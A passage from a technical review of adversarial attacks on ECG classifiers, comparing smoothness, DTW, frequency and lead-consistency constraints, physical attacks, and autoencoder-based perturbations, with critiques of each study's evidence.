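
The 74% combines targeted attacks on AF recordings with easier, untargeted attacks on the rest. Han and colleagues also don't give a success rate for ordinary PGD at the same bound, so their experiment can't show how much the smoothing weakened the attack. It does show that perturbations without square waves can fool this network most of the time, at a height of probably no more than 10 µV.

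They then tested whether these adversarial examples were isolated. Starting from one successful example, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every sample, smoothed the whole perturbation with the same five kernels and clipped it to the bound. They did this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every result. Across the test ECGs for which they had found adversarial examples, the procedure still produced an adversarial example in 87.6% of cases.

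The other tests reused those 1,000 traces. Han and colleagues joined the left part of one trace to the right part of another where the two crossed, and the network misclassified every spliced trace. The highest and lowest values of the 1,000 traces at each instant form a band around the original ECG. Han and colleagues made 1,000 new traces by picking a random value within this band at each instant and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them.

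*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, the 2020 journal version by Han, Hu and colleagues, presents this as a general technique for making new adversarial examples from known ones. It works partly because the new examples stay close to the old. Smoothing reduces random noise as well as zigzags, and the five kernels lower the noise's standard deviation from 5 to about 1.5. Samples from the band stray even less, because smoothing averages their independent random values towards the middle of the band, so a smooth trace along its edge would almost never come up.

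The tests therefore support the claim that a successful example has many successful neighbours. They do not support the preprint's stronger claim that all smooth signals in the band are adversarial. They also do not show how often ordinary noise on an unaltered ECG would fool the network, because every test began with a perturbation that PGD had already optimised. The neighbours help an attacker because a slightly distorted copy of the perturbation will often still work. However, *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on data from something like a smartphone.

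### A penalty on roughness

Chen and colleagues penalised roughness instead of limiting height. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) compares SAP to PGD and their attack, ECGadv, to the Carlini–Wagner attack, a method from image research. To find the closest ECG that gets the chosen answer, ECGadv minimises

$$D(x, x_{\text{adv}}) + c\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - Z_t(x_{\text{adv}})\Big)$$

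Here D is the distance between the original and altered ECGs, t is the class the attacker wants, and Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before it converts the scores into probabilities. The second term is positive while some other class outscores t. Once t has the highest score, the term is zero and the optimiser only has to reduce the distance. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. There is no amplitude bound, so the perturbation's size, smoothness and shape depend on the choice of D.

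Image researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Chen and colleagues used its square, but on ECGs this left small consecutive peaks that they considered almost impossible in a cardiac rhythm. They argue that people compare line graphs by overall shape, and they cite studies in which dynamic time warping (DTW) matched people's rankings of curve similarity better than the L2 norm did. DTW stretches and compresses two signals in time until they match as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Attackers need a gradient, and DTW doesn't have one everywhere, so Chen and colleagues tried Soft-DTW, a smoothed version that has a gradient everywhere.

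Soft-DTW was too slow. It compares every sample of one signal with every sample of the other, which means 81 million comparisons for a 30-second strip. Each iteration took 12.28 seconds of CPU time, compared with 0.05 seconds for the L2 norm, and one adversarial example took hundreds of iterations. At 300 iterations, that is about an hour with soft-DTW and 15 seconds with the L2 norm. Soft-DTW's results weren't clearly better either, as the example that Chen and colleagues show has suspicious spikes.

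They settled on a measure that takes the same 0.05 seconds per iteration, the variance of the differences between successive samples of the perturbation:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{Var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}),\qquad i = 2,\dots,n$$

A gradual change scores better than a zigzag because its differences are all small and similar, while a zigzag's alternate between large positive and large negative values. The variance is zero whenever all the differences are equal, which is true of any straight ramp δᵢ = a + b·i. Chen and colleagues are therefore incorrect to say that a distance of zero means that δ is constant and the altered ECG has exactly the original shape. Their attack keeps the altered ECG's average at zero, which rules out a constant offset but not a ramp centred on zero.

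A single ramp across a whole strip is fairly harmless. To tilt a 0.08-second ST segment by 0.1 mV, the ramp would need a slope of 1.25 mV per second, and after 30 seconds it would have moved the trace by 37.5 mV, far off the paper. Drift that changes direction now and then is a more serious problem. Suppose the heart beats once a second and δ rises at 1.25 mV per second for half of each beat and falls at the same rate for the other half. If the ST segment lies in the rising half, it tilts upward by 0.1 mV in every beat. The whole drift is 0.625 mV high, or more than 6 mm on paper.

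At 300 Hz, the differences between successive samples of this drift are about ±0.0042 mV, with a variance of 0.000017 mV². For a zigzag of ±0.01 mV, they are ±0.02 mV, with a variance of 0.0004 mV². By the smoothness measure, the conspicuous drift is therefore 23 times closer to the original ECG than the zigzag, which a reader might well miss. By the squared L2 norm, the zigzag is more than 300 times closer than the drift. Chen and colleagues also tested a combined distance, which adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm to the smoothness measure and so also penalizes tall drifts.

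A tilted ST segment would not have changed the correct label in that experiment, because the 2017 database has labels only for rhythms and noise. But PTB-XL and CPSC2018 have labels for ST changes, so a perturbation of their recordings that scores well on smoothness could still alter the feature that defines the diagnosis.

For each distance, Chen and colleagues ran 3,900 targeted attacks, all on ECGs that the network had classified correctly. They used 360 recordings each of normal rhythm, AF and other rhythms, along with 220 noisy ones, and tried to get each recording misclassified as each of the three other classes. Going by the percentages they report, the L2 attack failed 31 times, the smoothness attack once and the combined attack never. In 29 of the 31 L2 failures, the target class was normal rhythm. In 81% of comparisons, crowd workers judged the smoothness example closer to the original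 ECG than the L2 example.

These success rates are much higher than SAP's 74%, but they do not show that ECGadv is the stronger attack. Han and colleagues limited the perturbation to ε = 10, while Chen and colleagues let it grow as far as necessary. With no limit on size, an attack fails mostly because the optimiser stopped too early. To compare the methods, one would need to know how large the ECGadv perturbations were, or how many still worked at 10 µV. The two teams also attacked different networks.

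### Distances that allow shifts in time

Researchers working on time series in general, including motion-sensor data and other medical signals, continued to use DTW. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) argue in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* that signals with different meanings can be close in L2 distance. In one of their datasets, some signals from different classes were within an L2 distance of 2, but FGSM and PGD needed a bound of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of signals. An attack of that size could therefore turn a signal into a genuine member of another class.

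DTW works through a table of costs. For single-lead signals X and Z, the entry for sample a of X and sample b of Z is

$$M(a,b) = |X_a - Z_b| + \min\big(M(a-1,b-1),\ M(a-1,b),\ M(a,b-1)\big)$$

Each entry in the table is the difference between its two samples plus the smallest total accumulated on the way to them. The last entry is the DTW distance. The entries that lead to it form an alignment path, which shows the samples that DTW matched. A path that moves only diagonally matches the signals instant by instant, as the L2 norm does. A horizontal or vertical move matches one sample to more than one sample in the other signal.

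Belkhouja and colleagues avoid most of the computation by choosing a random alignment path in advance and measuring the distance along it. DTW uses the path with the smallest distance, so keeping the distance along any other path below a limit also keeps the DTW distance below that limit. The computation then grows in proportion to the signal's length instead of the square of its length. Different random paths also yield different adversarial examples from the same signal, whereas Soft-DTW gives only one. With full access to the network, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for every input in five featured datasets, one of them on atrial fibrillation. The researchers also report that training on these examples improved accuracy on unaltered atrial fibrillation data, while training on examples from the older attacks reduced it.

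Belkhouja and colleagues show theoretically that DTW is the looser constraint. The instant-by-instant match is one of the alignments DTW allows, so a DTW limit admits every perturbation within the same L2 limit, plus others that the L2 limit excludes. They see this as an advantage because it exposes weaknesses that L2 attacks miss. Whether the additional perturbations preserve the label depends on whether timing matters to the diagnosis.

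Diagnosing arrhythmias depends heavily on timing, which DTW can largely ignore. If one beat is delayed by 0.2 seconds in a trace with a perfectly flat baseline, DTW can match all the extra baseline samples before the beat to a single baseline sample in the original. After the beat, it can match the original's extra samples to a single sample in the altered trace, so the distance is zero. Evenly spaced beats and the irregular beats of AF could therefore be almost identical under DTW, apart from the P waves and f waves. Lengthening the PR interval from 0.16 to 0.24 seconds, past the normal limit of 0.20, would add equally little distance. Real baselines are not perfectly flat, so the actual distance is above zero, but it is unrelated to the clinical importance of the shift. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude the most extreme alignments because these produced signals unlike the original, but they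 did not base that limit on clinical intervals.

The same objection applies when researchers use DTW only to score the results. *TSFool* (2022), another attack on time-series classifiers, reports an average DTW distance of 0.64 from the original signals, compared with 1.17 for PGD. For a rhythm classifier, the lower distance is reassuring only if the attack also left the timing of the beats unchanged.

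### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa's *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) bases the constraint on statistical features of the signal instead of distances between samples. Such a constraint can miss large changes to an ECG. For example, the mean and variance, the simplest features of this kind, do not depend on the order of the samples, so shuffling all 9,000 samples of a 30-second strip into meaningless noise would leave both unchanged. ECGadv also holds these two statistics fixed, but only so that the network's normalisation step does not undo the perturbation. It relies on the smoothness measure to preserve the shape.

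Statistics that describe waves and intervals would be more useful. An attacker could keep the RR intervals, the PR interval and the height of the ST segment within set limits, and a cardiologist could interpret each limit. But software would have to locate the waves in every altered trace, and Clifford and colleagues observe that P waves are much harder to find than R peaks in noisy recordings.

### Smoothing at larger amplitudes

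Smoothing was still used in ECG research in 2025. Yang and colleagues adopted SAP's Gaussian kernels for their own adversarial examples. *CPR* singles out SAP as a threat because frequency-selective filters do not remove it, and warns that methods for cleaning altered ECGs often leave smooth perturbations in place. This is consistent with the table above, where the waves that smoothing weakens least have frequencies also found in a normal ECG.

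Jia and Liao kept the perturbation smooth but allowed it a larger amplitude. They wanted a universal perturbation, and they report that a 10 µV bound is too tight for this because heartbeats differ so much between people. Their bound is 10 to 20 times as high, at 0.1 mV for the limb leads and V1 and 0.2 mV for the other chest leads. They chose 0.2 mV after testing chest-lead limits from 0.02 to 0.60 mV, because at that level the success rate was above 90% and the altered traces still scored well on a similarity index.

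At every step, their method smooths the gradient with a low-pass filter and then a Gaussian kernel 50 milliseconds long, and adds the result to the perturbation. It then clips the perturbation to the bound, so a perturbation that reaches the bound can have a flat top with a corner at each end. SAP clips θ first and smooths it afterwards, which rounds off any sharp corners that clipping creates.

Jia and Liao also tested applying the filter and smoothing only after the attack had finished, with the same limits. On the network used to create the perturbation, this succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for smoothing at every step. On a different network, a ResNet, late smoothing succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 58.1%. This suggests that late smoothing can make an attack much weaker, as Han and colleagues assumed in their design. However, the late-smoothing version also used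 a different algorithm, DeepFool, to find the perturbation, which may explain part of the difference. On a third network, it did slightly better than Jia and Liao's own method.

Under a 10 µV bound, smoothing removes the only feature that makes a perturbation conspicuous. Under the larger bound of 0.2 mV, a smooth perturbation can still be 2 mm high on paper and as broad as a T wave, so a reader may see it clearly but mistake it for part of the heartbeat.

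## Limits set by recording devices and by agreement between leads

A small, smooth perturbation can still be one that no ECG machine would record, because every recorder filters out some frequencies and a 12-lead recorder calculates some of its leads from others. The filters matter most to someone who disturbs a recording in progress, since the perturbation must pass through them to reach the classifier, while agreement between leads matters most to someone who edits a file.

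### What a recorder removes

ECG electrodes also pick up signals that don't come from the heart. *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* (Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues, 2012) reports that a steady voltage of up to 200 mV can build up where an electrode touches the skin, while the heart's signal is generally 3 or 4 mV. Breathing and movement cause baseline wander, a slow drift of the trace up and down. Breathing at 15 breaths a minute causes drift at 0.25 Hz. Mains electricity adds interference at 50 or 60 Hz, and muscles add faster noise.

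Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, the American Heart Association's statement on recording standards, recommend that a 12-lead recorder keep everything from 0.05 Hz up to at least 150 Hz in adults. The lower limit may rise to 0.67 Hz if the filter does not shift any frequency in time. A heart beating 40 times a minute beats at 0.67 Hz, and slower rates are uncommon. A perfectly regular heartbeat has no component slower than the heart rate itself, so such a filter should remove only drift. (The irregular beats of AF do not fit this argument so neatly.)

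An ECG recorder's filters rule out some perturbations. A person editing a file can add a constant offset of 0.3 mV to every sample, but the recorder would remove the same offset if it entered at the electrodes. A recorder that cuts off everything above 150 Hz would also remove the fastest oscillations that PGD produces, which reach 250 Hz in a file sampled at 500 Hz.

A recorder cannot filter out much more without distorting the ECG. Kligfield and colleagues give the fundamental frequency as about 10 Hz for the QRS complex and 1 to 2 Hz for the T wave. Keeping only 1 to 30 Hz produces a clean, stable trace, but they call this range unacceptable for diagnosis because it distorts both the fast and the slow parts of the signal.

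The ST segment is especially easy to distort. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues recorded 45 patients with several filter settings. When the machine printed in real time with a lower limit of 0.5 Hz, the ST segment moved by a clinically significant amount in 42 of them, on average by 3 mm at its starting point. The filter shifted frequencies up to about 5 Hz in time, so that they no longer added up to the original shape, although it hardly weakened any of the heart's frequencies. When a computer applied the same limits after the recording, which can cancel the time shifts, the ST segment did not move.

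*Comparison of Baseline Wander Removal Techniques considering the Preservation of ST Changes* tested several methods on 5.5 million simulated signals. All of them were better than leaving the drift in place, but none restored the original ECG without changing the ST segment. A defender who tries to filter out slow perturbations has the same problem.

### Keeping a perturbation within the remaining frequencies

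ECGadv has a second version for recordings in progress, in which Chen and colleagues confine the perturbation with a spectral mask. The mask works on the perturbation's Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If θ is the raw perturbation and F the Fourier transform, the perturbation that the attack uses is

$$\delta = F^{-1}\big(m\cdot F(\theta)\big)$$

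where m(f) is 0 at each frequency the recorder removes and 1 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues set m to 0 below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz. Because the attack computes its loss after masking, it gains nothing from frequencies that a filter would take away.

This mask removes very little. A 30-second strip sampled at 300 Hz has 4,501 frequency components, spaced a thirtieth of a hertz apart from 0 to 150 Hz. Only two of them, 0 and 0.033 Hz, lie below 0.05 Hz. If the mask also removes one component for each of the two mains standards, it removes four in all. A perturbation can therefore satisfy the mask and still contain a lot of 100 Hz jitter. The mask ensures that the recorder does not filter out the perturbation, but another constraint is needed to make it resemble a heartbeat.

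A penalty is the softer alternative. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, subtract the following quantity from the score that their attack maximises:

$$\lambda\sum_f \big|M(f)\cdot F(f;\delta)\big|$$

Here F(f; δ) is the perturbation's component at frequency f, and M is the reverse of the mask above, with M(f) equal to 1 at the frequencies that the filters remove. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for using those frequencies. The filters remove whatever part of the perturbation remains there, along with any effect it had on the classifier. The filters in this study were much stricter than ECGadv's mask, since the classifier received only 0.5 to 50 Hz. They would remove 100 Hz jitter, but not a 20 Hz ripple on a flat baseline.

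### Low frequencies

A low-frequency perturbation is not necessarily plausible, although it avoids the jagged, high-frequency marks that PGD leaves. SAP's smoothing passes the lowest frequencies freely, and Jia and Liao keep their perturbation below 15 Hz. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari's spring 2026 thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, suggests that classifiers are also most vulnerable at low frequencies. Tiwari tested classifiers trained on the MIT-BIH database against FGSM, PGD, perturbations restricted to chosen frequency bands, and perturbations whose frequency content was learned by the attack. Perturbations at 0 to 5 Hz lowered performance most steeply. Performance fell more on the rarer classes than on the common ones. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, where much of the QRS complex lies, made the ECG classifiers significantly more robust.

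The two findings are compatible, because a band can matter without being the most damaging one. But the second is hard to interpret without a comparison. If "protecting" a band means preventing the attack from changing it, some improvement is almost guaranteed, since a restriction can never make the best possible attack stronger. Protecting another band of the same width would show whether the improvement is specific to 5 to 20 Hz.

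The range from 0 to 5 Hz also mixes two kinds of signal. The part below about 0.67 Hz is mostly drift, which a recorder may remove. The part from 0.67 to 5 Hz contains the main components of the T wave and much of what determines the level of the ST segment. A perturbation in this upper part passes through any filter fit for diagnosis. It can also change the features that a cardiologist reads, so a drop in accuracy at 0 to 5 Hz could mean that the network is fragile or that the perturbation altered the beat itself.

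Tiwari concludes that deep networks rely heavily on slow-wave structure, which can be the right evidence to use. The wide QRS complex and reversed T wave of a ventricular premature beat, for example, are slower features than the narrow spike of a normal beat. A large enough slow perturbation would therefore mislead a cardiologist too. Low frequency is good evidence that a perturbation could get through a recorder and some evidence that it will not look jagged, but it is no evidence that the perturbation preserves the label. If anything, slow perturbations need to be checked more closely for whether they change the correct diagnosis.

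### Unknown timing

An attacker who edits a file can place each perturbation where it has the most effect, but someone disturbing a recording in progress does not know when the recorder started or when the next beat will come. A perturbation that works only if it overlaps the T wave will therefore usually fail in a live recording.

The remedy comes from image research, where it is called Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of maximising the classifier's score for one alignment, the attack maximises the average over many:

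$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[\log P\big(t \mid x + T_s(\delta)\big)\big]$$

Tₛ shifts the perturbation by a random amount s, t is the class the attacker wants, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to t. The average is also taken over many ECGs x, which makes the perturbation universal. In practice, the attack draws a few random shifts at each step and follows their average gradient. Changes that help at one alignment but hurt at another cancel out, much as zigzags cancel under SAP's smoothing.

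Ono and colleagues use this form. The formula printed by Chen and colleagues instead shifts the whole altered ECG, which would keep the perturbation aligned with the beats. But in their tests, they shifted only the perturbation.

Averaging over shifts makes a perturbation less plausible. P waves, ST segments and T waves keep a fairly steady position relative to the QRS complex. A perturbation designed to work at any position cannot rely on this timing, so if its own timing is left to chance, its bumps will fall on different parts of different beats. On a trace, this looks more like tremor or drift than like an abnormal heartbeat. The fibrillatory waves of AF are an exception because they have no fixed timing relative to the QRS complexes.

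### ECGadv's simulated recordings

Chen and colleagues had no suitable equipment for a physical test, so they simulated one. For each of the 12 pairs of original and target class, they chose ten ECGs and made one perturbation from each. They passed each perturbation through one of two filters, then added it to 100 randomly chosen ECGs of the same original class, at 200 random shifts. One filter was the mask, and the other combined a conventional high-pass filter at 0.05 Hz with notch filters, which remove a narrow band, at 50 and 60 Hz.

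The classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 99.64% of the time overall. The lowest rate for any pair of original and target classes was 97.45%, for noisy recordings misclassified as normal. The two filters made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because they remove so few frequencies. A recorder limited to 40 or 50 Hz would have been a harder test.

These perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues also tried shorter ones, down to 5 seconds, reasoning that a brief disturbance is less likely to attract attention. Success fell considerably in most cases. It fell least when the target was "other rhythm", a mixed class that probably covers a wide range of signals, and it fell more slowly for AF than for the remaining targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network labels a whole strip as AF if any part of it looks like AF, as a cardiologist might.

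The 99.64% figure is little evidence that the perturbations are plausible. To make them work at most shifts and on unseen ECGs, Chen and colleagues required their average distance from the original to fall between a lower and an upper limit. The ordinary version of ECGadv instead looks for the adversarial example closest to the original. The cardiologists and crowd workers who judged ECGadv saw only traces from the ordinary version, so their favourable verdicts do not apply to these perturbations.

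### Adversarial beats

Ono and colleagues moved from simulation to a live recording. Their "adversarial beats" are universal perturbations shorter than one heartbeat, aimed at a network that sorts single beats into the five MIT-BIH groups. One was designed to make any beat look like a premature beat from above the ventricles, and the other to make it look like a ventricular beat. Each had to work after filtering and at any position within the beat, and its amplitude had to be low enough that heartbeat-detection software would not count it as an extra beat.

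In simulation, the first perturbation succeeded on 65.4% of beats and the second on 56.2%. These rates depend partly on a chosen threshold, because the method keeps lowering the amplitude bound as long as the success rate stays above that threshold. The threshold for the first perturbation was 65%, and a larger perturbation would probably have succeeded more often. For the second, Ono and colleagues had to lower the threshold to reach an acceptable amplitude.

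The amplitudes were still large. On a scale where a heartbeat runs from 0 at its lowest point to 1 at its highest, they were 0.19 and 0.40. For a beat spanning 1.5 mV, that is about 0.28 and 0.60 mV, or 28 and 60 times the 10 µV that Han and colleagues probably used. Even the smaller amplitude would exceed the height of the tallest normal P wave.

The live test involved one healthy participant, with ten two-minute recordings for each condition and 40 attempts in each attacked recording. The first perturbation produced about five more beats of the target class per recording than the untouched recordings had, and the second produced about three more. These increases are roughly 12% and 8% of the 40 attempts, far below the simulated rates.

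The five extra beats should be interpreted with some caution, because the network already misread about 12 beats in each untouched recording, or 7.8%, as premature beats from above the ventricles. Ono and colleagues report averages but not how much the ten recordings varied. The three ventricular beats are clearer evidence, since the untouched recordings had none.

Counting only the target class also hides part of the effect. During the attack aimed at ventricular beats, the network put about 45 beats per recording into a class that was neither normal nor ventricular, compared with about 12 in the untouched recordings. If any wrong label counts, this attack did much more than produce three false ventricular beats. Some of the 45 may not have been heartbeats. The total beat count rose from about 150 to 161, which could mean that the pulse was faster or that the attack failed to hide the perturbation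 from the beat-finding software.

The live and simulated figures are also calculated differently. The simulated rate is the share of perturbed beats that the network put in the target class, while the live figure is the increase over the untouched recordings. Without that subtraction, the first perturbation's count would be about 16 beats instead of five, but the network would probably have put most of those 16 in the target class anyway. The subtraction doesn't change the second perturbation's result, so its fall from 56.2% to about 8% is a clearer sign that the attack was weaker outside the simulation.

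Ono and colleagues observe that their perturbations are taller and less smooth than those in earlier, purely digital work, and that physical attacks on images and sound show the same tendency. They concede that an ECG specialist who looked at the recording could become suspicious. An attacker who perturbs a recording in progress has neither exact timing nor knowledge of the trace, and compensates with a larger perturbation. The perturbations are physically possible, since a recorder produced the altered traces, but they are neither imperceptible nor, by this account, natural-looking. They threaten systems in which only software reads the ECG.

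### How the limb leads depend on one another

A 12-lead ECG has a further constraint that a single-lead recording lacks. Kligfield and colleagues define the three standard limb leads as differences between the voltages at the left arm (LA), right arm (RA) and left leg (LL):

$$I = LA - RA,\qquad II = LL - RA,\qquad III = LL - LA$$

Adding leads I and III cancels LA and leaves LL − RA, so lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. This holds regardless of the patient's anatomy or the exact electrode positions. The augmented leads follow from the same three voltages. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting ECGs with language models, gives the formulas as aVR = −(I + II)/2, aVF = (II + III)/2 and aVL = (I − III)/2.

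Modern recorders measure two of the limb leads and calculate the other four. The six chest leads are independent measurements, so a 12-lead ECG contains eight independent signals.

These equations are linear, so if the original ECG x satisfies them, the altered ECG x + δ does so only if δ satisfies them too. For example, the change to lead II must equal the sum of the changes to leads I and III.

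Limiting the change to each lead separately does not guarantee that leads I and III still add up to lead II. Suppose that at some instant lead I is 0.5 mV, lead III is 0.3 mV and lead II is therefore 0.8 mV, and that an attack may change each by up to 0.1 mV. It could lower leads I and III to 0.4 and 0.2 mV and raise lead II to 0.9 mV. Leads I and III would then add up to 0.6 mV, so the mismatch with lead II would be 0.3 mV, three times the limit on any one lead. That is 3 mm on paper, although a reader would have to add two traces together to notice it.

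The table compares this perturbation with three that satisfy the rule and still change no limb lead by more than 0.1 mV. All values are in millivolts.

| Perturbation | I | II | III | aVR | aVL | aVF | Mismatch in lead II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, worst case | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | any | any | any | 0.30 |
| I and III rise together | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.075 | 0 | +0.075 | 0 |
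| I and III move apart | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| II and III rise, I unchanged | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0 |

The rule restricts the attack but still allows many perturbations. If leads I and III rise equally, each can rise by only 0.05 mV before lead II reaches its limit. Over a ten-second ECG sampled at 500 Hz, an attacker can choose 40,000 values freely instead of 60,000. The rule also does not protect the diagnosis. *LEAP-LLM* links infarction of the heart's lower wall to changes in leads II, III and aVF, and the perturbation in the last row of the table raises exactly those three. A perturbation that follows the rule could therefore imitate ST elevation in those leads, and the agreement between leads would make the imitation more convincing.

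SAP and ECGadv did not have to meet this condition because both attacked single-lead recordings. Jia and Liao's attack is on 12-lead ECGs, but its stated constraints are a bound for each lead, a frequency limit and smoothness over time, none of which links one lead to another. With a bound of 0.1 mV on every limb lead, the perturbation breaks the condition whenever it adds 0.1 mV to both leads I and III, because lead II would then have to change by 0.2 mV. This one example does not establish that other 12-lead attacks ignore the condition.

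Researchers who test classifiers against ordinary noise also overlook the agreement between leads. Besides the identical drift described earlier, *TRACE* includes a test that adds independent random noise to each of the 12 leads and another that sets two random leads to zero to imitate disconnected electrodes. But a disconnected left-arm electrode would disturb leads I and III and all three augmented leads. It would also disturb every chest lead, because the recorder measures those against the average of the three limb electrodes.

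### Whether a check would expose tampering

A simple and very sensitive check of an edited file is to subtract leads I and III from lead II at every sample and look for anything other than zero. If the file stores each lead to the nearest microvolt, rounding can account for at most 1.5 µV of the difference. Even a 10 µV perturbation, fitted to each lead separately, could leave a difference of up to 30 µV.

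Lossy compression can make this result harder to interpret. Kligfield and colleagues cite a recommendation that compressed ECGs stay within 10 µV of the original at each sample. If software compresses each limb lead separately, the errors in three leads can add up to a mismatch of 30 µV, as large as the 10 µV perturbation could produce. A mismatch of 0.3 mV would still stand out. The check also has to come before any step that rescales each lead separately, a step *TRACE* includes, because such rescaling generally breaks the rule in genuine recordings.

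An attacker can avoid detection by altering only the chest leads, which no such equation links, or by altering two limb leads and recalculating the other four as a recorder does. The check is therefore mainly useful against attackers who did not expect it, and a match is only weak evidence that the recording is unaltered. A mismatch shows that the leads changed after the recorder calculated them, but the cause could be tampering or ordinary processing.

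Checking that the leads agree does not help against a disturbance that enters through the electrodes. The recorder calculates the remaining limb leads from the voltages it measures, so they agree automatically. For instance, interference of 0.1 mV at the left-arm electrode produces the third row of the table and lowers every chest lead by about 0.03 mV. Physical attacks therefore pass this test without being designed to, although the only one tested on a person needed perturbations large enough for a specialist to notice.

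Other detectors rely on different signs of tampering. *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie, 2025) describes networks trained on ECGs from 54 people to recognise four-second segments in which another person's ECG replaced part of the original. The best models averaged 98% accuracy when the replacement was a single block of a quarter or half of the segment, and over 99.5% when it was many short fragments. The networks learned to detect the joins and differences between two people's heartbeats, and a small perturbation creates neither. An attacker could also try to fool them in the same way as the classifier, because they are neural networks too. Subtracting two leads from a third involves no trained model, so a perturbed ECG can pass that check only if its leads satisfy the equation.

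## Visible changes that look like real heart activity

Some researchers allow visible changes to an ECG as long as the result resembles a real recording. This permits larger changes, which are more likely to alter the features that cardiologists use for diagnosis. If those features change, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

### Changing an autoencoder's code

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an ECG into a list of numbers (its code), and a decoder, which turns a code back into an ECG. Yang and colleagues perturb the code instead of the voltages and let the decoder draw the altered ECG:

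$$\max_u\ L\big(f(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+u)),\,y\big)-\lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+u),\,x\big)$$

Here u is the change to the code, and L is the classifier's loss, as before. d is meant to measure how far the altered ECG is from the original, and λ is its weight, 0.1 by default. PGD searches for u using gradients backpropagated through the decoder to the code. One number in the code can affect a whole wave, or several leads at once, so a step tends to move many samples together instead of making neighbouring samples jump apart.

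The search takes 20 steps of 0.001 and allows each number in the code to change by up to 0.5. Together, the steps can move a number by at most 0.02, so the 0.5 limit has no effect unless the search starts far from zero. Neither figure is in millivolts, and the change in voltage on the ECG depends on the decoder, which might turn a small change in the code into a large one in the signal.

Yang and colleagues used these altered ECGs to train their model of heart function in children, not to attack an arrhythmia classifier. The model's main task was to detect a left ventricle that pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Its AUROC on this task was 0.94 when trained on 124,265 ECGs and 0.88 when trained on a tenth of them. Adding altered ECGs to the smaller training set brought the AUROC to within 0.03 of the full-data model's.

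The gain was larger for patients with pacemakers. At the strictest threshold, 30% instead of 40%, the AUROC of the model trained on a tenth of the data rose from 0.59 to 0.67. It rose only to 0.63 when Yang and colleagues perturbed the voltages directly. The confidence intervals for 0.67 and 0.63 overlap slightly, but the same pattern appeared at the other two thresholds they compared. Perturbing the code therefore seems to make better training examples. This is only indirect evidence that the traces look real, because the cruder voltage perturbations also improved the model and no cardiologist judged either kind of trace.

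### What a decoder guarantees

A decoder returns an ECG-like signal for codes similar to those used in training. It also returns a signal for any other code, and the formula does not prevent u from leading to a code that no real ECG has. The distance term and the small number of steps make this less likely but do not rule it out.

A second problem arises even when u is zero, because the decoded ECG is not identical to the original. The total change to the ECG is

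$$\delta=\big[\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))-x\big]+\big[\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+u)-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\big]$$

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, and the second is the effect of the attack. If the reconstruction error alone changes the classifier's prediction, the result does not show that the attack works. Researchers can check for this by also running the classifier on each ECG after reconstruction without the attack.

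Reconstruction can change the correct diagnosis too. Autoencoders usually learn by reducing the average squared error, to which small waves contribute little. For example, a one-second beat might have a P wave 0.1 mV high and 0.1 seconds long, a QRS complex 1.5 mV high and 0.1 seconds long, and a T wave 0.3 mV high and 0.2 seconds long. If the QRS complex is roughly a triangle and the other two waves are half sine waves, the P wave accounts for about 0.6% of the sum of squared voltages. An autoencoder could erase every P wave and still reproduce more than 99% of the signal by this measure, but a cardiologist could not identify sinus rhythm from the resulting trace.

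Rare rhythms are at particular risk. Bao and colleagues count only 73 recordings with atrial flutter and 27 with supraventricular tachycardia among the 21,799 in PTB-XL. Errors on so few recordings barely affect the average error, so an autoencoder trained on this database might redraw flutter as a more common rhythm. The redrawn ECG could look entirely natural but no longer show the flutter.

### Simulated heartbeats

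Equations that simulate a heartbeat are another source of constraints. The generator *SE-Diff* uses a simulator that McSharry and colleagues published in 2003, in which a point travels around a circle once per beat. The voltage z rises and falls as the point passes five positions on the circle, one each for the P, Q, R, S and T waves:

$$\dot z=(z_0-z)-\sum_{i=1}^{5}a_i\,\varphi_i\,e^{-\varphi_i^2/2b_i^2}$$

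Here ż is the rate at which the voltage changes, and i numbers the five waves. For each wave, φ is the angle from the wave's position to the point, a sets the wave's height and direction, and b sets its width. Just before the point reaches a wave's position, φ is negative, so a positive a pushes the voltage up. Just after, φ is positive and the voltage comes down. The term z₀ − z pulls the voltage back to a baseline z₀, which can drift slowly with breathing. Fifteen numbers (a position, height and width for each of the five waves) determine the shape of a beat.

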